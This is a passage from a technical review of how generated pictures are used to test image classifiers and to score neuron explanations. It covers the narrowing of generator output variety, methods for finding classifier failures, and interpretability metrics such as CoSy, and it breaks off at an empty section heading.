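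The clearest evidence that recent models draw a narrow range comes from the 2026 study by Adamkiewicz and colleagues, which applied the old GAN test to thirteen text-to-image models. They chose 200 ImageNet classes and had each model draw 500 pictures per class from the class name alone. They then trained a standard classifier, ResNet-50, on each set of 100,000 pictures and tested it on 50 real photographs per class. They also tested it on new pictures from the same generator. The table gives the accuracy for six of the models:

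| Source of training pictures | Year | Real photographs | Generator's own pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The decline is a trend with exceptions, such as Stable Diffusion 3.0, which did better than its predecessor XL. Versions that draw in only four steps usually did much worse than the models they came from, and the fast version of XL reached only 10.3%. The researchers found a similar decline when they trained networks to locate or outline objects.

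High accuracy on the generators' own pictures shows that the classifiers had learned their training data well. It also suggests that each generator's pictures, unlike real photographs, fall into neatly separated classes. Classifiers trained on real photographs were also increasingly accurate on pictures from newer generators. A classifier's score may therefore rise when a researcher switches to a newer generator, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

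Adamkiewicz and colleagues attribute the decline to a lack of variety as well as the damage to fine texture. Many of the worst sources combined high density with low coverage. Others, such as Stable Diffusion XL, scored low on both, which suggests that their pictures had drifted away from real photographs. That model often draws art-like images when the prompt doesn't mention a style.

Two simpler explanations account for little of the decline. Diffusion models usually draw pictures in a compressed form, which could lose detail, but compressing and restoring the real photographs before training lowered accuracy by only about 3 points. High default guidance is also an unlikely cause, because guidance was set low, at 2.

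### Short prompts and attractive pictures

A request for "a goldfish" does not specify the background, lighting, angle or number of fish, so the model has to fill them in. Newer models often put the object in the centre, in front of a blurred or plain background. To test whether longer prompts help, Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a language model describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences. Pictures generated from these captions covered much more of the range of real photographs, and classifiers trained on them performed better. The gains were largest for generators that had done worst with class names, but fine texture hardly improved.

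Models that follow prompts closely did worse when prompted with class names, perhaps because they add little that the prompt does not mention. Captions of real photographs are a best case, since a researcher who generates pictures because real ones are unavailable has no photographs to describe.

The improvement came from using many different captions, because a single detailed prompt allows less variety than a short one. In Kwon and colleagues' test of an unmodified model, the Vendi score of the pictures fell from 2.05 for the most basic prompts to 1.51 for the most complex. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that generating five pictures from each of 100 captions per class worked less well than using 500 captions, especially for the generators that benefited most from captions.

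Developers may also narrow a model's range by filtering its training pictures for beauty. A filter that removes badly lit, cluttered or awkwardly framed photographs would also remove many unusual examples. Adamkiewicz and colleagues describe the newer models' output as "aesthetic-centric", which fits this explanation. But they compared finished models that differed in size, design and training data, so they could not separate the effect of filtering from the other causes.

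### Preference training

Many developers also train image models on human preference, usually with a reward model that scores one picture at a time. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, show why this can lead to a single kind of picture even if raters have no preference for typical ones. Suppose a model's pictures for a prompt fall into kinds, where kind k has share wₖ and average reward rₖ. As training proceeds, the shares change at the rate

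dwₖ/dt = wₖ (rₖ − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward over all the model's pictures. Any kind that scores above average grows, and its growth raises the average that the others have to beat. If two kinds start with equal shares and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one has 73% of the pictures after 10 units of training time and 99% after 50. A slight preference for one camera angle is enough to eliminate the others.

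The equation leaves out the KL penalty, which keeps a model near its starting point and would normally stop the process earlier. Liu and colleagues also left the penalty out of the standard method in their experiments, because it slowed improvement in quality. The model trained with that method drew nearly identical faces from the same viewpoint when prompted for a cute young woman. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports near-identical faces from FLUX.1-dev after preference training, even with prompts for different people. In *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), a modified method kept more variety than standard preference optimisation, and the gap widened as training went on.

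Training may reduce variety even when the reward has nothing to do with taste. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, studied a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 that its developers had rewarded only for drawing the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The share of fully correct pictures rose from 51% to 91%. Zhang and Liu predict that variety among pictures from the same prompt falls wherever this share rises, because training can steer many different seeds towards the same successful picture.

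The same training also let the model draw things it had almost never drawn before. For 31 prompts about position, such as a cup to the left of an umbrella, the original model failed in all 32 attempts at each prompt, while the trained model succeeded 93% of the time. A researcher who can name the unusual cases may therefore get a better probe set from the trained model, though perhaps with less variety in each case. The trained model still failed in some unusual cases, such as a brown orange, which it colored orange.

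### Measuring the missing variety

In *Image Generation Diversity Issues and How to Tame Them*, Dombrowski, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measure the variety of a generator's pictures with their Image Retrieval Score. They match each generated picture to the most similar training picture, then divide the number of different training pictures matched by the size of the training set.

A small sample cannot match every training picture, so researchers use the number of repeats to estimate the score for an unlimited sample. They then divide it by the score for real pictures, because the networks that measure similarity miss some real variety too. In one example, 1,277 real frames from heart ultrasound videos matched 1,159 of 7,465 training videos, while 1,159 generated frames matched only 692. The estimated scores were 86% for the real frames and 12.3% for the generated ones, so the generator had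 about 14% of the real variety.

The best ImageNet generator that Dombrowski and colleagues tested scored 77%. The smallest model in the same family scored 46%, although the two had almost the same coverage score (0.97 and 0.95). These models draw from class labels, so the figures do not carry over directly to text prompts. In a small text-to-image test, they asked DeepFloyd IF for people in various jobs without mentioning gender. Its pictures scored about 50% against a balanced set of men and women, the same as if one gender were missing completely. For the prompt "human", the model drew only women.

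A single score cannot show which attributes lack variety. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) asked people about one attribute at a time, such as the colour of apples or the material of coffee cups. Raters saw two sets of eight pictures, counted the different colours or materials in each, and chose the more varied set. In a pilot with known answers, raters were right only 27% of the time when the question did not name an attribute. They were right 53% of the time when it did, and 78% when they were also asked to count before choosing. General impressions of variety are therefore a poor way to check a probe set.

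The main study compared five models on 86 pairs of a concept and an attribute and, together with the pilot, collected 24,591 ratings. Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 were rated the most varied, while the older Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 were not rated significantly more varied than any other model. This seems to contradict the decline that Adamkiewicz and colleagues found, but the two studies tested different models and measured different things. The raters compared the models only with each other, so even the most varied ones could be far less varied than real photographs.

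Like a coverage score, counting ignores proportions. A set with seven red apples and one green one has as many colours as a set with four of each.

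## Testing image classifiers with generated pictures

Researchers test image classifiers on generated pictures either to estimate how accurate a classifier will be in use or to search for kinds of picture that it gets wrong. A generator that produces mostly typical pictures is a bigger problem for the estimate, which needs every kind of picture in its real proportion. A search needs only one clear example of a failure, and the example counts even if the generator produces it once in ten thousand attempts. Typical pictures still slow the search and leave some failures undiscovered, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a classifier is reliable.

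### Estimating accuracy

Plain prompts can make a classifier look far too accurate. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, asked the text-to-image model Imagen for realistic photographs of three classes. They then tested ResNet-50 on the pictures, ignoring confusions between closely related classes:

| Class | Failures on generated pictures | Failures on ImageNet test photographs |
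|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | 16% |
| Fly | 0.48% | 8% |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | 18% |

Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generated pictures are "more canonical and conservative" than the photographs. Mislabelled photographs may account for some of the gap, but a researcher who relied on the generated pictures would still have badly underestimated the failure rate.

More varied prompts can instead make the score too low. In *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) used three recent generators to build a counterpart to CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. All 17 classifiers they tested had been trained on the real photographs, and all scored lower on the generated pictures, by 1.8 to 9.1 points. Each prompt specified a subtype, a setting, a camera angle, the lighting and a pose, and a fifth of the prompts also included difficulties such as blur or a half-hidden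 object. Shrinking the pictures from 512 pixels across to 32 also left them with smoother textures than real photographs. The set still had poor coverage, with a recall of only 0.26, so a score can be too low even when many kinds of picture are missing.

The generated set also exaggerated differences between classifiers. MobileNetV2 and ViT-Base/16 were less than 1 point apart on real photographs (94.1% and 95.0%) but almost 8 points apart on generated ones (85.0% and 92.8%). The seven networks trained only on CIFAR-10 all lost at least 7 points, while nine of the ten pretrained on ImageNet lost less than 5.

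Generated pictures may be more reliable for ranking classifiers than for estimating their error rates. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026) used four generators to recreate ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears from captions. They trained 90 network designs on the generated pictures alone, then measured each network's error on new generated pictures and on real photographs. For each generator, networks that made more errors on generated pictures also tended to make more on real ones. With Qwen-Image, a straight line fitted to the results accounted for 92% of the variation.

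This pattern doesn't hold across generators. Of the classifiers that Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained, the one that scored highest on its own generator's pictures (99.2%, for the fast version of Stable Diffusion XL) scored second-lowest on real photographs. Comparing classifiers on one generator's pictures is therefore safer than comparing scores from different generators.

Even with a single generator, a classifier's good score on generated pictures does not guarantee that it will do well on real ones. Odunlami and colleagues prove that if real and generated pictures do not overlap, a flexible enough network can be almost perfect on the generated pictures and wrong on almost all the real ones. They built such a network by training it on generated pictures with correct labels and real pictures with inverted labels. Its error was 0.5% on generated pictures and 99.25% on real ones. Ordinary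 training would almost certainly never produce this network, but a test on generated pictures alone could not detect its failure on real ones.

A guarantee is possible if neither the classifier's output nor the true label probabilities can change abruptly between similar pictures. In that case

error on real pictures − lowest possible error ≤ P(a real picture lies outside U)

where U is the region around the generated pictures that the classifier gets right. The region extends further around pictures that are far from any change of label. The guarantee is therefore only as good as the generator's coverage, and it is empty for real pictures that resemble nothing in the probe set.

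### Searching by prompt

Wiles and colleagues mainly wanted to find failures, and their search needs no list of suspected weaknesses:

1. Generate pictures of a class from a plain prompt and keep those that the classifier gets wrong.
2. Have a captioning model describe these pictures.
3. Generate new pictures from each caption and check whether the classifier fails on them more often than on pictures from the plain prompt.

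ResNet-50 classified 0.0014% of the plain fly pictures as bees, compared with 0.72% when the caption added "it is on a flower". It classified 0.00047% of the plain crayfish pictures as chain-link fences, compared with 1.73% of pictures of crayfish in nets. Both failures also occurred with real photographs. Among 30 photographs from Google Images for each search phrase, the number of flies classified as bees rose from zero to two when the phrase included a flower, and the number of crayfish classified as fences rose from zero to four when it included a net. These samples are too small to estimate how common the failures are.

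Because the pictures were typical, this search needed many of them and was still incomplete. Wiles and colleagues generated 9.1 million plain pictures of Persian cats to measure how often ResNet-50 mistook them for snow leopards. They found that a green background raised the overall failure rate to 0.64%. The search missed the effect of snow, which raised the rate to 8.15% when the researchers named it in a prompt. The generator also produced some unusual examples too often. About 9% of its crayfish were blue, compared with an estimated 1 in 10,000 real ones.

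In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) got unusual pictures by describing them in the prompt instead of waiting for them to appear by chance. They generated 40,000 pictures of cars and sorted them into 100 combinations of colour, background and type. With the prompt "An image of a car", at least one combination made up less than 0.01% of the pictures. When they named each combination equally often, every combination made up at least 0.5%, where an even split would be 1%.

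Testing every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. For pictures of minivans, Metzen and colleagues listed values for viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations. They used combinatorial testing to pick a smaller set in which every possible trio of values occurs at least once. This left 1,230 combinations to test. For each one, they generated 16 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ran the classifier on them. They then ranked the combinations by the classifier's median confidence in the right or wrong class.

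In a test of five ImageNet classifiers, some mistook minivans for snowplows in pictures generated from a prompt for a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. VGG16, an older network, did so for 25% of the pictures, and ViT-B/16 for 30%. Changing only one of size, colour, weather or background never raised ViT-B/16's rate above 3%, so a search that varied one attribute at a time would have missed most of the problem.

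Metzen and colleagues found the same failure in real photographs, but at a different rate. They selected 16 photographs that matched the prompt from a large web collection. The newer network, ConvNeXt-B, had mistaken only 1% of the generated minivans for snowplows, but it made this mistake on 6 of the 16 photographs, and VGG16 made it on 8. The generated pictures seem to have been too easy even though the prompt was deliberately unusual, but 16 hand-picked photographs allow only a rough comparison.

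Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models*, try to find the worst combinations with fewer pictures. They use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each test on the basis of earlier results. They turned an ImageNet version of ViT-B/16 into a detector of dogs and listed 1,032 combinations of weather, place, time of day, colour and viewpoint. The search then works as follows:

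1. Test ten random combinations, with 50 generated pictures each.
2. Fit a simple statistical model that predicts the detector's accuracy from the attributes.
3. Test the combination that seems most likely to give a lower accuracy than any so far.
4. Add the result to the data, refit the model and choose again.

The detector's accuracy was above 99% on ImageNet photographs. On generated pictures it was 98% for white dogs seen from the side on a sunny beach, 66% for blue dogs seen from behind in foggy mountains at night, and lower still for some other combinations. The search found all of the worst-performing tenth of combinations after testing roughly 300 to 400. Combinatorial testing was barely better than choosing combinations at random.

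That comparison depends on what the researcher wants. Combinatorial testing spreads its tests evenly, while Bayesian optimisation concentrates them where earlier failures suggest more. The model that Le Coz and colleagues chose adds up the effects of individual attributes, so it would probably miss the orange minivan, whose attributes do little harm on their own. They acknowledge that their search can overlook a combination that is difficult for a different reason from the rest.

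Le Coz and colleagues did not check whether the failures also occur on real photographs, and some would be hard to check because blue and green dogs hardly exist. Some failures may also come from the generator. Almost all its pictures of a green dog in the mountains on a rainy night looked like cartoons, but the problem disappeared when the researchers replaced rain with snow.

### Searching the latent space

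Other researchers search without words. Many generators build a picture from a list of numbers called a latent vector, and a small change to the numbers can alter the picture's shape, pose or colour. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, change the vector until the classifier changes its answer. They guide the search with the score

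fitness = confidence in the right class − highest confidence in any other class

which falls below zero when the classifier gets the picture wrong. The search has four steps:

1. Start from a picture that the classifier gets right and make 25 slightly different copies of its latent vector.
2. Generate a picture from each copy and compute its fitness.
3. Stop if any fitness is below zero.
4. Otherwise keep the ten vectors with the lowest fitness, combine pairs of them, add random noise, and return to step 2, up to 250 times.

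They ran this search with three kinds of generator: a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses pictures into latent vectors and learns to rebuild the pictures from them; GANs; and a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. The five tasks were handwritten digits, house numbers, CIFAR-10, and two ImageNet classes (teddy bears and pizzas). They used a small network to classify the handwritten digits and versions of VGG for the other tasks.

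A changed answer is a mistake only if the picture still shows the original class, so 364 people judged the results, two for each picture. The table gives the number of misclassified pictures that both people accepted as valid and that had kept their label, for searches with the larger of two step sizes:

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 (36%) | 42 of 96 (44%) | 12 of 87 (14%) |
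| House numbers | 8 of 66 (12%) | 15 of 83 (18%) | 4 of 95 (4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 (10%) | 5 of 69 (7%) | 37 of 87 (43%) |
| Teddy bears | 9 of 14 (64%) | 23 of 85 (27%) | 46 of 87 (53%) |
| Pizzas | 15 of 25 (60%) | 44 of 99 (44%) | 63 of 73 (86%) |

Overall, only a third of the apparent failures were usable. The share was 30% for both VAEs and GANs, and 38% for diffusion models. Smaller steps raised the overall share only from 33% to 38%. The VAE's high shares on the ImageNet classes come from very few pictures, because the classifier recognised only 14 of its 100 starting teddy bears and 25 of its pizzas.

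Realistic pictures did not always show the intended object. People accepted 94% of the diffusion model's misclassified "teddy bear" pictures as pictures of real objects, but only 56% of the accepted pictures still showed a teddy bear. A search that lowers the classifier's confidence in "teddy bear" can succeed by turning the bear into something else.

Maryam and colleagues relied on people's judgments and did not look for the same failures in real photographs. Such a check would be difficult because the search returns individual pictures. A change in a latent vector doesn't come with a description, such as "flies on flowers", that a researcher could use to find photographs.

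### Validity and rarity

Researchers can raise the share of valid pictures by staying close to a generator's average output or by filtering out doubtful pictures. Both methods tend to exclude unusual pictures along with invalid ones.

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) tests the first method by limiting how far latent vectors can lie from the average. Without a limit, two assessors accepted as valid 11 of 25 digit pictures (44%) that had changed a classifier's answer. With a moderate limit, they accepted 80%. But pictures near the average are usually typical ones, so the limit probably reduces variety.

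Filtering by another model has a similar effect. Le Coz and colleagues kept a picture only if CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, matched it better to its own prompt than to any of the other 1,031 prompts. For some prompts they had to generate hundreds of pictures to keep 50. The filter removed pictures that showed the wrong thing, but it could also remove correct pictures that were hard to recognise. Recht and colleagues found that classifiers do better on photographs that more people recognise, so the pictures that remain are probably easier for the classifier too.

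Suppose 20% of the valid pictures are unusual, and a filter keeps 95% of the typical ones but only 60% of the unusual ones. Unusual pictures then make up 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.76), or about 14%, of the valid pictures that remain. A stricter filter would make the estimate worse, even though the probe set would look cleaner.

Metzen and colleagues rank combinations by median confidence, which a few invalid pictures can hardly change, so they do not need to filter the pictures. But the median can hide a real failure that affects only a minority of the pictures in a combination.

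Some newer methods start from existing pictures whose labels are known. *DILLEMA* (2025) alters ImageNet pictures using language and diffusion models, and people found that only 1 of 300 altered pictures no longer matched its label. The method did less well with pedestrians in driving scenes, where 84.6% of pictures passed, although this figure comes from only 15 questions. Altering real pictures makes it easier to keep test inputs valid, but it mostly produces pictures similar to those the researcher already has.

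Human judges can also be allowed to say they are unsure, rather than having to call each picture valid or invalid. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) separately measures how many pictures keep their label, how realistic they look, and how often people are unsure of the label. A researcher can then keep a strange-looking picture if its label is clear and set aside any picture whose label is ambiguous.

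### The same answer from different evidence

Even when a system gives the same answers on real and synthetic pictures, it may be using different parts of them. In *Quantifying Fidelity*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) compared 2,126 pairs of driving images, each made up of a frame from a real video and a computer-graphics copy of the same scene. Matching the scenes largely rules out a distortion found in other generated tests, where some kinds of case appear too often or too rarely.

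They studied three networks, one for predicting the steering angle, one for marking the drivable road and one for marking the lane lines. For each picture, they looked for the smallest set of pixels that would change the network's output when replaced. They averaged the results of several searches to map these pixels, then measured the difference between the maps for real and synthetic pictures.

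Agreement between outputs poorly predicted agreement between maps. The rank correlation between output similarity and map difference would be strongly negative if scenes with more similar outputs also had more similar maps, but it was −0.21 for steering, −0.09 for drivable road and +0.13 for lane lines. A network can therefore pass a test on synthetic scenes by using cues that it doesn't use on the road, and its score may not carry over to scenes where those cues differ.

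In a pilot test on one pair, Safaei and colleagues adjusted the synthetic picture so that its drivable-road output would match that of the real picture. The mismatch between outputs fell by 74%, but the difference between the maps grew by 16%. When they included the maps in the adjustment, the average difference on held-out scenes fell for all three networks, by 0.064 for steering, 0.025 for drivable road and 0.008 for lane lines. The lane-line improvement was tiny compared with the differences in the scenes used to set the threshold, a tenth of which were above 0.58. The maps also depend on the method used to find the decisive pixels, which gives different results from one run to the next.

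## Scoring neuron explanations with generated pictures

Generated pictures can also test a claim about one part of a network. A neuron in an image classifier produces a number, its activation, for every picture, and several methods try to describe in words which pictures make that number high. Labelled photographs that match such a description rarely exist, but a text-to-image model can generate pictures from it. This works for any unit, meaning any single quantity inside a network, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space. Researchers test units of language models similarly, using generated text.

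The test is very good at telling a correct explanation from a random one, but poor at catching an explanation that covers only part of what a unit responds to. It can also overrate an explanation that holds only for typical examples.

### CoSy

Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, made this idea into a general test with three steps:

1. Put the explanation into a prompt, such as "realistic photo of a close up of [concept]", and have a text-to-image model, usually Stable Diffusion XL, draw 50 pictures.
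2. Run the network on these pictures and on a control set of real photographs, and record the neuron's activation on each.
3. Score how much higher the activations are on the generated pictures.

The control set is usually the validation photographs of the dataset that the network was trained on. Let a stand for the activation on a control photograph and b for the activation on a generated picture, with n control photographs and m generated pictures. The first score is

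AUC = (number of pairs with a < b) / (n × m)

This is the chance that a random generated picture activates the neuron more than a random control photograph does. It is 0.5 for an explanation with no connection to the neuron and 1 for a perfect one. The second score is the mean activation difference,

MAD = (mean of b − mean of a) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the control activations. If the controls average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the generated pictures average 3.0, the MAD is 4. AUC cannot rise any further once every generated picture beats every control photograph, whereas MAD has no upper limit.

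Kopf and colleagues describe their generated pictures as "prototypical" for the explanation. They assume that a good explanation describes an input that strongly activates the neuron, and typical examples are a fair test of that. But people who read "bird" next to a neuron will probably expect it to respond to penguins too. Read this way, an explanation should predict the neuron's activation for any picture, and typical examples are not enough to test it.

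### Checks on neurons with known labels

Each neuron in a classifier's output layer stands for one class, so its correct explanation is known. Kopf and colleagues took 50 ImageNet classes, generated 50 pictures of each, and used them to score explanations of the output neurons in four networks. The correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for randomly chosen names. The average MAD was between 6.5 and 13.1 for correct names and close to zero for random ones.

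The results for random names suggest that these neurons were not simply responding to artefacts in the generated pictures. If they responded to the look of generated pictures in general, any explanation would score above 0.5. In all four networks, the median activation was higher on generated pictures of a class than on real photographs of it, but the difference was small compared with the spread between classes. One would expect typical pictures to produce a small difference in this direction.

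However, this is an easy case. The developers trained each output neuron to respond to its whole class, including unusual members, so typical pictures give nearly the same result as a representative sample. The explanations were also either exactly right or random. A hidden neuron may respond to only part of a category, and a labelling method is more likely to give it a nearly right explanation than a random one.

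The generated pictures were also very alike. Kopf and colleagues compared five prompts, using CLIP to measure the similarity of the pictures. For ImageNet classes they chose the close-up prompt because its pictures were the most similar to real photographs, at 0.72, although "photo of [concept]" reached 0.71. The close-up pictures were more similar to one another (0.89, compared with 0.84), so the choice gained very little realism and lost some variety. Pictures from a second generator, Stable Cascade, were even more alike, at 0.92 to 0.94.

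Kopf and colleagues repeated the test for six classes with ten seeds, and the AUC averaged 0.998 with a standard deviation of only 0.0007. The standard deviation does not measure any bias that all the pictures share.

### Explanations that are hard to draw

The image generator can cause a low score. Kopf and colleagues used CoSy to compare three labelling methods on hidden neurons in six networks. The average AUC ranged from 0.73 to 0.96 for INVERT, which picks labels from an annotated dataset, and from 0.78 to 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect, which picks them with CLIP. INVERT chooses labels by their AUC on real photographs, which may give it an advantage. MILAN, which writes free-form descriptions, scored lower, from 0.44 to 0.65.

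MILAN's explanations included "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing". Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that such phrases are hard for a text-to-image model to draw, and that this probably accounts for much of MILAN's low score. They add that explanations should be understandable to people, so one that is hard to draw is partly at fault itself. That argument holds for "nothing", but anyone can find the white areas of a photograph. Neurons in early layers often respond to simple colours and patterns like these. All the methods scored lower on early layers, and some of that drop may come from the difficulty of drawing such features rather than from poor explanations.

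### The "pets" neuron

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use a small example to show how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron is active only for pets, and a researcher shows it six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It is active for the first three. An explanation can then be scored by its hit rate or its explained share. The hit rate is the share of pictures showing the concept that activate the neuron. The explained share is the share of pictures activating the neuron that show the concept.

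| Explanation | Hit rate | Explained share | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Cat | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 50% | 100% | 50% |

"Dog" has a perfect hit rate although it explains only two thirds of the activations. "Animal" explains all of them, but the neuron is silent for half of the animals. The last column, intersection over union, divides the number of pictures with both the concept and an active neuron by the number with either. Only "pet" gets full marks on it. (Oikarinen and colleagues call the hit rate precision and the explained share recall. Other papers use these names the other way round.)

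CoSy's scores behave much like the hit rate. Every picture generated from "dog" is supposed to show a dog, so the probe set provides no evidence about what else activates the neuron. The control photographs may include cats, but these are unlabeled and usually a small minority. If the neuron responds equally strongly to dogs and cats, "dog", "cat" and "pet" all get the same score.

This problem comes from testing only pictures of the stated concept, so even a perfect generator would not solve it. Typical pictures cause a different error, which favours explanations that are too broad. Suppose a neuron responds to every typical bird but responds to unusual birds no more than to photographs of other things, and that 60% of real birds are typical, compared with 95% of generated ones. If almost no control photographs show birds, the explanation "bird" has an AUC of about 0.98 (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5)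 on the generated pictures, but would have 0.80 on a representative set of birds. The generated pictures would give this overly broad explanation about the same score as the correct class names in Kopf and colleagues' check. Classifier-free guidance makes the error more likely, since it steers a generator towards typical pictures.

One of Kopf and colleagues' smaller experiments suggests that broad explanations are especially vulnerable to the bias toward prototypical samples. They generated 50 pictures for each of a series of terms, starting with "ladybug" and "pug" and becoming more general up to "entity". The pictures for general terms were no more varied than those for specific ones, so an explanation that covers far more kinds of things isn't tested on a wider range of pictures. If a generator drew mostly dogs and cats when asked for an animal, even "animal" would score well for the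 pets neuron.

### Two tests for a score

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pets example into two tests that any score for explanations should pass. Both start from a unit and a set of inputs with the correct labels:

- The missing-labels test removes the label from a random half of the inputs that carry it. This imitates an explanation that is too specific, as "dog" is for the pets neuron.
- The extra-labels test gives the label to random other inputs until twice as many carry it. This imitates an explanation that is too general, such as "animal".

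A sound score should fall in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues counted a fall if it was more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and passed a score if it fell for more than 90% of units in both tests. They ran the tests on units from image and language networks, and also on simulated units that matched their labels perfectly. Of 18 scores, only five clearly passed:

- correlation between the activations and the labels
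- cosine similarity, which is close to correlation but does not subtract the averages
- intersection over union
- the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the hit rate and the explained share
- AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall

The table gives the percentage of real units for which some of the scores fell:

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
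| Hit rate | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Explained share | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| AUC as CoSy uses it | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Both of CoSy's scores fail the missing-labels test. The AUC in the table measures how well the activation predicts the label. A different version, which measures how well the label predicts whether the unit is active, fails the extra-labels test instead.

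Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose a unit is active for exactly the 10 pictures out of 10,000 that carry its label, and five of them lose the label. The hit rate stays at 100%, because the unit is still active for all five pictures that keep the label. The other five join 9,990 inactive pictures in the control group, but they are so few that the AUC only falls from 1 to 0.99975. The explained share drops to 50%, which takes the F1 score from 1 to 0.67. Many units are active this rarely, and developers train sparse autoencoder features (units that re-express a network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary) to be rarely active.

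A score that fails a test can still be useful. Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how consistently each score ranked correct explanations above wrong ones for units with a known function. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0, correlation reached 0.88, CoSy's AUC 0.76 and MAD 0.70. The hit rate, which fails the missing-labels test, reached 0.80, almost the same as the F1 score's 0.81. The choice of score probably matters most when the competing explanations are similar, such as "dog" and "pet".

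### Adding real photographs

Oikarinen and colleagues also give a reason why CoSy's choice of scores makes sense. CoSy treats the generated pictures as positives and all the control photographs as negatives, but nobody has checked whether some of those photographs also show the concept, so the labels are in effect incomplete. A score that is sensitive to missing labels would mark down a correct explanation for every unlabelled example among the controls, so a less sensitive score is better here. Kopf and colleagues' own results support this, since the average AUC for correct names stayed at 0.98 or 0.99 when they removed the real photographs of the tested class from the control set.

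The price is that the score cannot detect a narrow explanation, and Oikarinen and colleagues therefore advise against relying on it alone. They suggest measuring the hit rate on generated data and the explained share on real data, then joining them in the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hit rate × explained share / (hit rate + explained share)

For the pets neuron, this gives 0.80 for "dog", 0.50 for "cat", 0.67 for "animal" and 1 for "pet". The second measurement can be inexpensive because only the photographs that strongly activate the neuron need labels, which crowd workers or another model can provide.

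This remedy works for narrow explanations but not for the bias of typical pictures, because the hit rate is still measured on generated pictures. For the neuron that responds only to typical birds, every photograph that activates it shows a bird, so the explained share of "bird" is 100%. The F1 score is 0.97 with the generated hit rate of 95%, but would be 0.75 with the real hit rate of 60%. Oikarinen and colleagues also suggest having a model label all the inputs, including real ones, which would avoid this problem to the extent that the model recognises unusual examples.

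Several recent papers report results on real photographs alongside those on generated pictures, and the two do not always agree. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, have a language model propose labels for a neuron, generate five pictures for each, and use the neuron's average activation to guide the next proposal. They avoid AUC in this search because it so often reaches its maximum. They then compare the final labels with those of other methods, including DnD, which has a language model summarise descriptions of the pictures that activate a neuron most. For the real pictures they use SigLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a text, and correlate its ratings with the neuron's activations. These are the averages for 100 neurons of a network that recognises scenes:

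| Method | AUC on generated pictures | Correlation on real pictures |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.94 | 0.036 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.89 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.84 | 0.016 |
| DnD | 0.84 | 0.057 |

DnD shares last place on generated pictures and comes first on real ones. LINE has an advantage in the first column because it chose its labels by their effect on generated pictures. The ranking also differed between the two measures for a smaller scene network, but LINE came first on both for networks trained on ImageNet. All the correlations are very low, perhaps partly because most photographs have nothing to do with a given label. The correlations are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for judging a single explanation.

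In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) combine the same kinds of score and also use real photographs to find better labels. For each photograph that strongly activates a neuron, they look for the most similar one that activates it less than average. A neuron that responds to cartons might get the label "cat", because cats like to sit in cartons. A photograph of a cat without a carton, which activates the neuron less, shows the label is wrong. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) also supplements its generated pictures with two measures based on real ones.

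A correlation on real photographs indirectly checks how well an explanation handles unusual examples. If a penguin fails to activate a "bird" neuron, the score falls, as long as SigLIP recognises the penguin as a bird. But unusual examples are a minority of any ordinary collection, and none of these correlations is calculated separately for them.

### Verification in later systems

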